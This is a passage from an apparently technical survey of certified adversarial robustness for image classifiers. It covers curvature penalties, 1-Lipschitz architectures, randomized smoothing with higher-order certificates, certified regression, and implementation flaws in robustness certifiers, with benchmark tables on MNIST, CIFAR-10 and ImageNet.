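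CRT makes a network slightly less robust to attacks than adversarial training alone does, but it allows the network's robustness to be certified. After CRT with γ = 0.01, the four-layer sigmoid network classified 94.65% of images correctly under attack, compared with 96.26% after PGD training. No image could be certified at a radius of 0.5 after PGD training.

### The results of 2020

For comparison, Singla and Feizi chose two methods that they describe as based on interval-bound propagation, which is interval arithmetic applied layer by layer. CROWN-IBP and COAP both train on a provable bound on the worst-case loss. On MNIST at a radius of 1.58, each cell gives accuracy and then certified accuracy:

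| Layers | CRT, softplus | CROWN-IBP, ReLU | COAP, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.68% / 69.79% | 89.49% / 44.96% | 89.33% / 44.29% |
| 3 | 97.43% / 57.78% | 87.77% / 44.74% | 89.12% / 44.21% |
| 4 | 95.60% / 53.19% | 84.40% / 43.83% | 90.17% / 44.66% |

CRT was better on both measures at every depth, but its lead in certified accuracy shrank from 25 points with two layers to 9 points with four. The other two methods' results hardly changed with depth. At a radius of 0.5, CRT's lead was only 3 to 4 points. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, CRT with two layers certified 54.39% of images at a radius of 1.58, compared with 48.61% for the better of the other two methods. With four layers, the figures were 49.6% and 48.08%.

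The results on CIFAR-10 were weak. These networks used the penalty with γ = 0.01 but no adversarial training, and the certified radius is 0.5:

| Layers | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, penalty | Certified, no penalty | Certified, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46.23% | 45.42% | 14.10% | 26.50% |
| 3 | 48.57% | 50.31% | 0% | 18.28% |
| 4 | 46.04% | 48.28% | 0% | 21.07% |

Fully connected networks are poor at classifying photographs, so accuracy was low even without the penalty. The penalty raised accuracy by about two points on the two deeper networks, perhaps because it reduced overfitting. But even for the best of these networks, the bounds could certify only about a quarter of the test images.

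### Lowering curvature without a proof

Other methods penalise an estimate of the curvature at the training images rather than a bound on it. Singla and Feizi cite two from 2019, one by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and one by Qin and colleagues, which reached about the same robustness to attacks as adversarial training.

Mustafa and colleagues penalise the length of the margin's gradient and the norm of its Hessian at each training image, for every rival class. Computing the whole Hessian would take too long, so they use ten steps of gradient ascent to search for the direction in which it acts most strongly. Each step multiplies the Hessian by a vector, which takes about as much computation as backpropagation. They then hold the direction fixed while differentiating with respect to the weights, for the same reason that v can stay fixed in the gradient of the spectral norm.

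The tests used two versions of PGD, each with 50 iterations and 10 random restarts. On MNIST, the Hessian penalty and a penalty on the gradient alone both worked well up to an attack size of 4.0, beyond which the Hessian penalty did better. On Fashion-MNIST, the Hessian penalty also outperformed the gradient penalty, but adversarial training was better up to 4.0.

These penalties can miss sharp bends between the training images. In the softplus example with β = 400 from the section on activations, the second derivative is practically zero at x = 0, so a penalty evaluated there would not reduce the sharp bend near x = 0.5. We could still compute a sound K for a network trained this way, but nothing in the training would have kept it small.

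A network's architecture can also limit curvature. Entesari and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Srinivas and colleagues that caps curvature with a centred version of softplus and a Lipschitz-bounded form of batch normalisation. It again improved robustness empirically. In *The Curvature Rate λ*, Poschl (2025) extended the idea to higher derivatives by penalising how fast their size grows with order. Poschl estimated this growth rate from the first few derivatives and tested the penalty on MNIST and a two-dimensional toy problem. This estimate cannot replace the bounds M_k that a certificate needs, because it covers only a few orders.

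Papers on flat networks often discuss the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights rather than the image. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), for example, measures second derivatives of this kind. These derivatives describe the effect of changing the weights while the image stays the same, so they can't bound the effect of changing the image.

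### Building from 1-Lipschitz layers

A penalty discourages a large bound but still allows it. Building the network from 1-Lipschitz layers rules out a large Lipschitz constant. An ordinary layer is 1-Lipschitz if its weight matrix is orthogonal, which means that the matrix preserves all lengths. One way to ensure this is to train an unrestricted matrix θ and use exp(θ − θᵀ), which is always orthogonal, as the weight matrix.

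Brau and colleagues describe another design, called CPL, which combines the activation with a residual connection:

x ↦ x − (2/‖θ‖²)·θᵀσ(θx + b)

where b is the vector of offsets. If the activation's slope lies between 0 and 1, the Jacobian is the identity minus a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between 0 and 2. Its own eigenvalues therefore lie between −1 and 1, whatever the value of θ. A related design, SLL, replaces ‖θ‖² with a separate divisor for each unit, which avoids computing a spectral norm.

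With smooth activations, the layerwise algorithm just adds up the layers' curvature constants, because every Lipschitz constant in it is 1. By the formula for residual layers, a CPL layer adds at most 2s₂ times the length of the longest row of θ, where s₂ is the activation's largest second derivative. For tanh and rows of length 1, this bound is 1.54.

In a 1-Lipschitz network, the margin between two scores can change by up to √2 per unit of distance, so its Lipschitz bound L is √2. Its curvature bound K is √2 times the sum. Suppose the margin is 0.4 and its slope at the input is 1. The Lipschitz radius is then 0.28, and a curvature certificate gives a larger radius only if K is below 2.9. With four tanh layers of the CPL type, this requires the rows of θ to be shorter than about 0.34. The 1-Lipschitz design doesn't limit the length of these rows, so a curvature penalty is still useful.

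Short rows make the layer closer to linear. Apart from the offsets, if we multiply θ by a small number c, the layer computes tanh(cθx)/c instead of tanh(θx), which approaches θx as c shrinks. A layer with zero curvature can only reflect, shrink or preserve directions in its input.

Such networks also need a loss that rewards large margins, because a 1-Lipschitz network with tiny margins has tiny certified radii. A common choice subtracts √2·ε from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy, where ε is the desired radius. The correct class's score must then exceed the others by more than that amount to stay the highest. Brau and colleagues say that dividing the scores by a larger constant, called the temperature, improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers ordinary accuracy.

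### The results of 2024

Entesari and colleagues first consider a loss that directly rewards a large certified radius on each correctly classified image. Their closed form makes this possible, but evaluating it for every training image takes a lot of computation, so they penalise the global K instead. They adjust the penalty's weight after every batch, raising it when recent training accuracy is above 60% and lowering it when accuracy is below that. The weight is supposed to stay at or above 0.01, although the printed formula uses a minimum where it should use a maximum.

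The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over two training runs. The three radii are about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. CRM is an earlier method, which *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes as enlarging margins while penalising the Lipschitz constant.

| Network | Parameters | Training | Accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
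|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 convolutional, 2 dense layers | 0.7M | Standard | 79.95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | | CRM | 58.57% | 36.25% | 18.36% | 7.37% |
| | | Curvature penalty | 61.15% | 49.53% | 33.36% | 16.95% |
| 6 dense layers | 4M | Standard | 61.89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | | CRM | 60.63% | 42.73% | 24.75% | 12.6% |
| | | Curvature penalty | 62.1% | 52.09% | 40.8% | 29.17% |
| 1-Lipschitz, 4 residual layers | 1M | SLL | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
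| | | SLL with curvature penalty | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |

On the two networks without 1-Lipschitz layers, the curvature penalty gave higher accuracy than CRM and more certified images at every radius. For the dense network, the curvature certificate was larger than the Lipschitz one on every test image, because the penalty had lowered K enough to satisfy the break-even condition.

The SLL network is a harder test because its Lipschitz bound is already small by design. Adding the penalty lowered accuracy by 4.0 points and raised certified accuracy by 1.6, 4.3 and 5.1 points at the three radii. Part of this gain may have little to do with curvature, since a higher temperature can also raise certified accuracy at large radii while lowering ordinary accuracy. A fair comparison would need a plain SLL network tuned to the same 53.2% accuracy, which Entesari and colleagues don't report.

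### The Lipschitz-only records

Since then, the largest improvements have come from networks that control only the Lipschitz constant. The strongest deterministic certificates as of December 2026 appear to be those in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), whose network keeps its weight matrices orthogonal throughout training. The optimiser updates each matrix by multiplying it by exp(A), where Aᵀ = −A, instead of adding a correction. Because exp(A) is a rotation, the matrix stays orthogonal. The steps are small enough that the first few terms of the exponential series approximate exp(A) well enough, and once per pass through the data the optimiser removes the accumulated error by replacing each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

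LipNeXt also avoids ordinary convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a filter acting on a single channel, with wrap-around edges, preserves all distances only if it has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and uses the orthogonal matrices to do the mixing.

On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues report these results for their own and earlier Lipschitz networks:

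| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Large (2022) | 136M | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL X-Large (2023) | 236M | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68M | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64M | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, with generated images | 512M | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

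The best curvature-penalised network of 2024 certified 52.09% at 36/255, about 19 points below the smallest LipNeXt. That LipNeXt has 16 times as many parameters, and the training methods also differ, so the gap doesn't measure the value of curvature control. In the SLL rows, increasing the network's size from one million to 236 million parameters raised the certified percentage at this radius from 45.0% to 64.8%.

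The larger LipNeXt, with 256 million parameters, certified more images than the smaller one at a radius of 36/255 but fewer at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and counter it by adding images generated by a diffusion model to the training set. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

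On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, a LipNeXt with two billion parameters reached 57.0% accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. BRONet, trained with generated images, certified 40.7% with only 86 million parameters. The difference was larger at a radius of 1. A separate network that Hu and colleagues trained for that radius certified 22.4% of the images, while LiResNet, an earlier design with 51 million parameters, certified 14.2%.

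### Curvature control at that scale

No published work appears to have controlled the curvature of a network of this size. LipNeXt's activation takes the absolute value of some channels, so its slope jumps at zero and the network has no finite curvature bound K. Its final pooling layer, which takes the square root of a sum of squares, has a similar kink where all its inputs are zero.

We could smooth |z| as in the section on activations, which gives a slope of tanh(βz/2) and a curvature constant of β/2. With orthogonal weights, each layer adds at most β/2 to the sum, so the bound on the margin's curvature for 32 layers is about 23β, before counting the pooling layer. In the example with a margin of 0.4 and a slope of 1, the curvature certificate is larger only if K is below 2.9, so β must be below 0.13.

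With such a soft activation, a unit's slope exceeds 0.9 only when its input has a magnitude above about 23. The network is 1-Lipschitz and any two CIFAR-10 images are at most 55 apart, so the inputs to at most five units in a layer can change by 23 between two images. Most units would therefore have to weaken the gradient or, if their offsets keep them far from zero, act almost linearly. Either way, the network would lose much of what makes its Lipschitz certificate strong. Tighter curvature bounds could ease this conflict, because the current sum adds the sharpest bend of each of the 32 layers, and these may not all occur for the same input.

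### What low curvature costs

The measured loss of accuracy varies widely. CRT at γ = 0.01 lowered the four-layer MNIST network's accuracy by 0.4 points. On CIFAR-10, Entesari and colleagues' penalty did not reduce the dense network's accuracy but lowered the convolutional network's by 19 points. Their training rule partly explains this difference, because it keeps raising the penalty as long as training accuracy is above 60%. The convolutional network could easily exceed 60%, so the rule could lower its accuracy much further in return for a larger certified radius.

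Low curvature does not in itself prevent a good certificate. Suppose two images of different classes are a distance d apart, with margins g and −g, and the margin is flat at both. Along the line between them, the slope has to steepen over the first half and return to zero over the second. With curvature K, the margin can fall by at most Kd²/4 in total, so

K ≥ 8g/d²

At the smallest possible K, the second-order radius at either image is √(2g/K) = d/2. No classifier can guarantee more for both images, so the ideal margin for this pair also has the lowest possible curvature. Halving the distance between the images quadruples the required K but only doubles the required Lipschitz constant. A curvature penalty therefore increases faster than a Lipschitz penalty as classes get closer, although the achievable radius is d/2 with either bound.

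In practice, the restriction is tighter because training penalises the bound and not the true curvature. The four-layer sigmoid network trained at γ = 0.01 had a curvature bound K of 10.2, while the largest curvature found at test images was 1.7. The penalty may have kept the network from learning functions with a true curvature near 10, because their bounds would have been much larger.

There is little theory on how much expressive power a network loses when its curvature is limited. The approximation proofs that Brau and colleagues list for 1-Lipschitz networks use GroupSort or ReLU activations, so they do not apply to networks with limited curvature.

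## Adding noise to obtain bounds that do not depend on depth

The bounds so far come from a network's weights, and keeping these bounds small means restricting the network. Randomized smoothing leaves the network unchanged and certifies a different classifier built from it. To classify an image, we add random noise to many copies of it, run the network on each copy and predict the most common class. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls the method model-agnostic. It works with any classifier because the certificate depends only on how often the classifier predicts each class.

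Suppose the noise in each pixel is normally distributed with standard deviation s. Let f(y) be 1 if the network assigns the input y to the predicted class and 0 otherwise, and let p(x) be the average of f over all noisy copies of x. The smoothed classifier keeps its prediction as long as p stays above ½, since no other class can then be more frequent. The predicted class's margin over all other classes combined is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. We can use p − ½ as the margin, because rescaling a margin leaves every radius unchanged.

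### Why averaging bounds every derivative

The function f jumps between 0 and 1, so it has no useful derivatives, but p is smooth. Moving the input only moves the bell curve that weights the values of f, so we can differentiate the bell curve instead of the network. Along a unit direction u, let z be the noise in that direction divided by s, which makes z a standard normal variable. Then

p′ = E[f·z]/s and p″ = E[f·(z² − 1)]/s²

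where E is the average over the noise.

The network affects these formulas only through f, which is always between 0 and 1. The first average is largest if f is 1 wherever z is positive and 0 elsewhere, which gives 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. The second is largest if f is 1 wherever z is above 1 or below −1. This gives 2φ(1) ≈ 0.484, where φ is again the standard normal density. Swapping the zeros and ones gives the same sizes with the opposite sign, so

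M₁ = 1/(s√(2π)) ≈ 0.399/s and M₂ ≈ 0.484/s²

With s = 0.25, the slope of p is at most 1.6 and its curvature at most 7.7. These limits are the same for any number of layers and for both ReLU and tanh activations.

Singla and Feizi proved a slightly weaker curvature bound in 2020, showing that the Hessian of a smoothed 0/1 classifier has eigenvalues between −1/s² and 1/s². Their proof bounds the contributions of z² and −1 separately, and bounding them together roughly halves the bound.

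Each further derivative replaces z² − 1 with the next Hermite polynomial, such as z³ − 3z for the third. The same argument gives M₃ ≈ 0.755/s³ and M₄ ≈ 1.40/s⁴. The Hermite polynomial of order k averages to zero and its square averages to k!, so at every order

M_k ≤ √(k!) / (2s^k)

### The standard certificate

Dividing p − ½ by M₁ gives a Lipschitz radius of s√(2π)(p − ½). This radius can't exceed 1.25s, even if the network classifies every noisy copy correctly, because dividing by M₁ allows for a slope of 0.399/s everywhere, while p can be that steep only where p = ½. If p is 0.99, only 1% of the copies are assigned to other classes, too few to produce such a steep slope.

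For a given p, the slope is largest if f is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. The largest slope is then φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/s. By the chain rule, the slope of Φ⁻¹(p) is the slope of p divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so it never exceeds 1/s. We can therefore treat Φ⁻¹(p) as a margin with Lipschitz constant 1/s. It reaches zero at p = ½, so the certified radius is

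r = s·Φ⁻¹(p)

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this certificate in 2019. For p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, it certifies a Euclidean radius of 1.16. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof and notes that no larger radius can follow from p alone. The smoothed version of a linear classifier reaches p = ½ at exactly the certified radius.

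Using the runner-up's probability as well can increase the radius. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, compare the formula above with the two-class form

r = (s/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most frequent classes. If p₁ = 0.45 and p₂ = 0.2, the one-class formula certifies nothing, but the two-class formula gives 0.36s.

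### Adding the gradient

Two groups independently studied whether the gradient of p could enlarge the radius, as the gradient of the margin does for unsmoothed networks. Levine and colleagues derived the same Euclidean certificate as Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) did in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*.

Their certificate is larger than the radius we would get by putting M₂ into the second-order closed form, because it finds the worst network consistent with the measured p and gradient. Averaging over all other directions reduces the problem to one function f(z), whose values lie between 0 and 1. Moving the input by r multiplies the weight of each point z by e^(rz/s − r²/(2s²)). We choose f to minimize the shifted average while keeping E[f] and E[f·z] equal to their measured values. Lagrange multipliers show that this f is 1 wherever the exponential lies below some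 straight line in z, and 0 elsewhere. An exponential curve crosses a straight line at most twice, so f is 1 on a single interval. In the full input space, the worst network's predicted class therefore occupies a slab between two parallel boundaries.

As an example, let p = 0.8. The steepest possible gradient is φ(0.84)/s = 0.28/s, and we suppose that the actual gradient is half of that, 0.14/s. The only slab with these two values has one face 1.02s from the input and the other 1.68s away on the opposite side:

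- Its probability is Φ(1.02) − Φ(−1.68) = 0.80.
- Its slope is (φ(1.02) − φ(1.68))/s = 0.14/s.

If we move the input a distance r towards the nearer face, the probability becomes

Φ(1.02 − r/s) − Φ(−1.68 − r/s)

It falls to ½ at r = 1.01s, which is the certified radius, compared with 0.84s from the standard certificate. If the gradient has its maximum length, the farther face is infinitely far away and the two certificates agree. If the gradient is zero, the faces are equally far away and the radius is 1.27s.

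The certificate is tight because the slab is a possible classifier. It has exactly the measured probability and gradient length, and its smoothed version changes class at the certified radius, so no method that uses only these two numbers can certify a larger radius.

The most favourable case, a gradient of zero, shows how much the gradient can add. All radii are in units of s:

| p | Lipschitz radius from M₁ | Standard certificate | Curvature radius from M₂ | Tight second-order certificate |
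|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 1.27 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.29 | 1.64 |
| 0.99 | 1.23 | 2.33 | 1.42 | 2.58 |

The gradient helps most near the decision boundary, as it does for unsmoothed networks. At p = 0.6 it can multiply the radius by 2.7, but at p = 0.99 it adds at most 11%.

Levine and colleagues consider the possible gain small and, because the certificate is tight, call this a fundamental negative result. Two rival regions on opposite sides of the input are enough to make the gradient zero, so a zero gradient does not imply that rival classes surround the input evenly enough that no single direction is very dangerous. In the two-region case, each region holds half of the rival probability, so the radius is close to the standard certificate for (1 + p)/2. For p = 0.8, that certificate is 1.28s, compared with 1.27s in the table.

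On a two-dimensional test set of interlocking spirals, they found only marginal increases for most points. The larger increases were mainly at points in the middle of a class with the other class on several sides, where p is near a peak and its gradient is small.

### Estimating the gradient

The certificate needs an upper limit on the length of the gradient. Backpropagation can't supply it, because a network that outputs only a class label has no gradient. Instead, both groups use the identity

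∇p(x) = E[ε·f(x + ε)]/s²

where ε is the noise added to the image. We multiply each noise vector by the network's 0 or 1 and take the average.

The average contains an error in every pixel, and these errors add up. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that a useful approximation of the whole gradient would take 10 billion samples for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet image. The Euclidean certificate requires only the gradient's length, which is easier to estimate. To estimate it, Levine and colleagues pair the samples, take the dot product of the two vectors in each pair and average the results. The number of samples needed still grows in proportion to the number of pixels. On MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, they needed 10 million samples per image to see significant gains.

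Mohapatra and colleagues split the samples into two halves, average the vectors within each half and take the dot product of the two averages. This uses every pairing between the halves, so the number of samples needed grows only as the square root of the number of pixels. Suppose that p = 0.8 and the true gradient is zero, and that we want to prove that its length is at most half the maximum, with a 0.1% chance of error. According to the two papers' error bounds, a CIFAR-10 image requires about 1.8 billion samples with separate pairs but only about 17,000 with two averages.

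With the better estimator, sampling is no longer the main obstacle. Mohapatra and colleagues tested the certificate with 200,000 samples per CIFAR-10 image and 1.25 million per ImageNet image, and Euclidean certified accuracy still improved only marginally, as the tight bound would suggest.

Levine and colleagues also proposed dipole smoothing, which avoids estimating the gradient. For every noisy copy x + ε, they also classify x − ε. If the network misclassifies both, the two errors lie in opposite directions, and moving the input towards one moves it away from the other. The certificate uses the share of pairs in which the network classifies both copies correctly. For p = 0.8, the radius is 0.84s if errors never occur in opposite pairs, 0.90s if they occur independently and 1.27s if they always occur together. The number of samples needed doesn't depend explicitly on the number of pixels.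 With a million samples, the method modestly improved results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, mostly for images with small radii.

### Larger gains in other norms

The Euclidean radius depends only on the worst direction, which is straight down the gradient. Using the gradient can extend the certified region much farther in other directions. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the region is convex and that the distance it extends never decreases as we turn away from the worst direction.

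This matters for ℓ1 changes, where the worst case is to change a single pixel. In an extreme case, p = 0.8, the gradient has its maximum length, and every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image contributes equally to it. Only a linear classifier can have such a gradient, so the certified region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The boundary is 0.84s away along the gradient, but 47s away if we change only one pixel. Without the gradient, we could certify only 0.84s in the ℓ1 norm.

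Real classifiers are less extreme, but Mohapatra and colleagues still found significant gains for ℓ1 changes and for Euclidean changes limited to an image's red channel. Smoothing with uniform noise certifies more for ℓ1 changes but does poorly for Euclidean ones.

### Why ℓ∞ certificates shrink

For ℓ∞ changes, smoothing certifies only small radii in high dimensions. A change of size r in each of d pixel values has Euclidean length r√d, so the standard certificate gives an ℓ∞ radius of sΦ⁻¹(p)/√d. For s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this is 0.021 on CIFAR-10, or about five of the 255 brightness steps. On ImageNet it is 0.003, less than one step.

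Other noise distributions can't improve this much. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered noise drawn independently for each pixel from any symmetric, continuous distribution with standard deviation s. For p₁ ≥ ½, they proved that the ℓ∞ radius is at most

(s / (2√(2d))) · (1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂)

In the CIFAR-10 example, with p₂ = 0.01, this limit is 0.064, only three times the Gaussian radius. For any ℓp norm with p above 2, the radius shrinks at least as fast as d^(−(1/2 − 1/p)).

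Their proof uses a network that adds up all the pixels and compares the sum with a threshold. Independent noise terms partly cancel, so the noise in the sum is only about s√d. A change of size r in every pixel shifts the sum by rd, which is comparable to the noise when r is only about s/√d. We could compensate by increasing s in proportion to √d, but pixel values only range from 0 to 1, so for large d the noise would hide the image.

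### All the derivatives together

Kumar and colleagues note that their limits apply only to certificates based on p₁ and p₂, and that more information could in theory give larger radii. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that, with Gaussian noise, enough information removes the limits altogether, because the derivatives of p at x, taken together, determine p everywhere.

The bound on M_k shows why. The remainder of the Taylor expansion after a distance r is at most M_k·r^k/k!, which is no more than

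(r/s)^k / (2√(k!))

For any r, the factorial eventually outgrows the power. At r = 2s, the bound is 1.46 for order 5, 0.27 for order 10 and 0.0003 for order 20. For the margin tanh(x), by contrast, M_k grew roughly as k!, and no order could certify a distance beyond π/2.

The Taylor series of p therefore converges to p at every distance. If an order-k certificate accounts for all directions exactly, the region it certifies approaches the true region where p stays above ½ as k grows. This holds in every norm, so Kumar and colleagues' limit does not apply to higher-order certificates. The true region can still be small if the smoothed classifier is fragile. It also excludes points where the predicted class has the most votes but less than half of the total.

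Nobody has turned this result into a practical ℓ∞ certificate. Even the first-order term requires estimating the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, and the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of pixels. Mohapatra and colleagues, who describe their method as a proof of concept, used 4 million samples per CIFAR-10 image to show a small improvement in the ℓ∞ radius. Higher-order terms would add the obstacles described in the section on third and higher derivatives.

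### What smoothing costs

A smoothing certificate applies to the majority vote over noisy copies, not to the original network. We therefore have to use the smoothed classifier to get the guarantee, and it may be less accurate because noise hides detail. For the same reason, more noise doesn't always give a larger radius. If raising s from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers p from 0.99 to 0.8, the radius falls from 0.58 to 0.42.

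We also can't compute p exactly for a neural network, so we estimate it from N noisy copies and use a lower confidence limit. The guarantee then has a small chance of being wrong, often set at 0.1% per image. At that setting, the lower limit on p is 0.001^(1/N) even if all N copies receive the same class. This caps the radius at 2.46s for 1,000 copies, 3.81s for 100,000 and 4.35s for a million.

The two-class formula requires confidence limits for several classes at once. *Position* (2025) uses a lower limit for the leading class and an upper limit for the runner-up. Delattre and colleagues show that splitting the allowed error between only these two can be invalid, because the same samples also determine which class is the runner-up. Dividing the error by the number of classes is safe, but it widens the limits on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Delattre and colleagues reduce this widening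 by grouping the rare classes together.

They also derive a larger radius that uses the Lipschitz constant of the network being smoothed. Networks trained on noisy images tend to be locally smooth, so this constant may be small. But the radius is a certificate only if we prove a bound on the constant, and for a deep network, that bound could again depend on depth.

Smoothing is therefore competitive with the curvature certificate mainly on larger networks. Singla and Feizi report that their curvature-trained networks with two and three layers achieve higher certified accuracy than randomized smoothing. Their certificate is also deterministic, whereas smoothing relies on random sampling that can require 100,000 or more forward passes per image.

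### Certified regression

Recent work applies gradients and variances to regression, where the output is a number rather than a class. The smoothed prediction is the average output over noisy copies of the input. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) notes that this does not require retraining the original model. For regression, the certified radius is the distance within which the prediction cannot change by more than a chosen tolerance τ.

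Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, start with the variance C of the outputs over the noisy copies. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving the input by r changes the average by at most √C·√(e^(r²/s²) − 1). Setting this equal to τ gives

r = s·√(ln(1 + τ²/C))

If b is the length of the smoothed prediction's gradient, a linear trend accounts for s²b² of the variance. Treating this part separately gives a tighter limit on the change:

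br + √(C − s²b²) · √(e^(r²/s²) − 1 − r²/s²)

For small r, the second term is close to ½Kr², where K = √2·√(C − s²b²)/s². This is again a second-order certificate, with a curvature bound that comes from the variance.

For s = 0.5, C = 0.04 and τ = 0.1, the variance alone certifies a radius of 0.24. The gradient can be at most √C/s = 0.4. The certified radius rises to 0.29 if the gradient is 0.2, and to 0.40 if it is zero. As in classification, using the gradient helps most when the tolerance is small compared with the spread of the outputs.

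Zhang and Frank tested a version that also uses the mean and the known limits of the output. One task was to predict the angle of a rotated MNIST digit to within 10 degrees, and the other was to predict a person's age from a photograph to within six years. They compared it with α-smoothing, an earlier method that uses only the probability that a noisy output falls in an acceptable range. Each method used its best noise level, and the table gives the mean radius over 100 images:

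| Task | α-smoothing | Mean and variance | Mean, variance and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit angle | 0.120 | 0.090 | 0.210 |
| Age | 0.817 | 1.651 | 2.152 |

Adding the gradient multiplied the mean certified radius by 2.3 for angles and 1.3 for ages. But the statistical guarantee is weaker than in classification, because the confidence limits for the variance and gradient are exact only as the number of samples goes to infinity. When Zhang and Frank attacked the angle predictor, 2 of the 100 certified radii were larger than the change the attack needed. In the worse case, the attack succeeded at 39% of the certified radius.

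## Checking a certificate before relying on it

The earlier theorems assume exact spectral norms and exact scores, but a program only approximates both. A published radius may also cover fewer rival classes or use different input units than a reader expects.

### Norms computed from below

Power iteration estimates a matrix's spectral norm from how much the matrix stretches the current vector, so the estimate is too low until that vector points in the direction of greatest stretch.

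Take a matrix with 4 and 3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its spectral norm is 4. We start power iteration from (0.01, 1), which is almost at right angles to the direction of greatest stretch, and compare it with Gram iteration, a method that approaches the norm from above:

| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.000 | 5.000 |
| 1 | 3.000 | 4.285 |
| 2 | 3.001 | 4.048 |
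| 3 | 3.004 | 4.002 |
| 5 | 3.035 | 4.000 |
| 10 | 3.919 | 4.000 |

A program that stops when the estimate changes by less than 0.001 would stop after one round and return 3.00. With a margin of 1.2, that estimate gives a certified radius of 0.40, but the correct constant gives only 0.30. The starting vector is plausible, because in a layer with 1,024 inputs, a random vector of length one typically has a component of about 0.03 in any given direction.

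Small errors in the spectral norms also accumulate. Singla and Feizi estimated each norm with 25 rounds of power iteration. Each term of their curvature bound K for a four-layer network multiplies between two and six of these norms, so if each norm is 1% too low, K can be 6% too low.

Gram iteration replaces the matrix W by WᵀW, whose spectral norm is the square of W's, and repeats this step. It then takes the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries and is never below the spectral norm. Taking one square root per round undoes the squaring. The result is an upper bound on the spectral norm of W, however many rounds we run.

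The Frobenius norm of the original matrix is also an upper bound, but a loose one. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, simple closed-form bounds of this kind overestimated the norm of each hidden layer by a factor of 4 to 16, and these errors multiplied over the layers to a factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰. For convolutions, the bound from four reshaped filter matrices, described earlier, is also safe.

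### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Even a correct method can have a faulty implementation. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) presents a Lipschitz certifier written in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about code. The proof shows that if the program certifies an output at size ε, every input within Euclidean distance ε of the original receives the same class. The program runs Gram iteration with exact fractions. After each round, it shortens the matrix entries to 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the resulting error. The proof covers fully connected ReLU networks without offsets and assumes that the network computes without rounding error.

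Tobler and colleagues also found three flaws in an earlier certifier by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson:

- To avoid dividing by zero, the code for power iteration added 10⁻⁹ to the length of a vector before dividing by it. For layers with very small weights, this made the computed norm far too low.
- If all the scores were equal, the program certified the output at every radius, although such an input lies on the decision boundary.
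- For extremely small weights, rounding produced a Lipschitz constant of zero.

To exploit the first flaw, they took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which doesn't change the function a ReLU network computes. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of the test images were both correctly classified and certified at a radius of 1.58. Attacks of that size succeeded on 8,682 of the images it had certified.

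These flaws suggest two quick tests for any certifier. Rescaling neighbouring layers of a ReLU network in this way should leave every true radius unchanged, so a large increase in the computed radius indicates an error. The certifier must also return a radius of zero for any input whose top two scores are tied.

On normally trained networks, the earlier program's totals were nearly right. It certified 95.76% of MNIST test images at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.74% for the verified program. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.141, the figures were 46.42% and 46.12%. But the verified program is slow because it uses exact fractions. It took 17 minutes to compute the norms for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* reduced the CIFAR-10 time to 19.5 seconds by multiplying the matrices in 64-bit arithmetic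 and adding a proven bound on the rounding error.

### Rounding in the network

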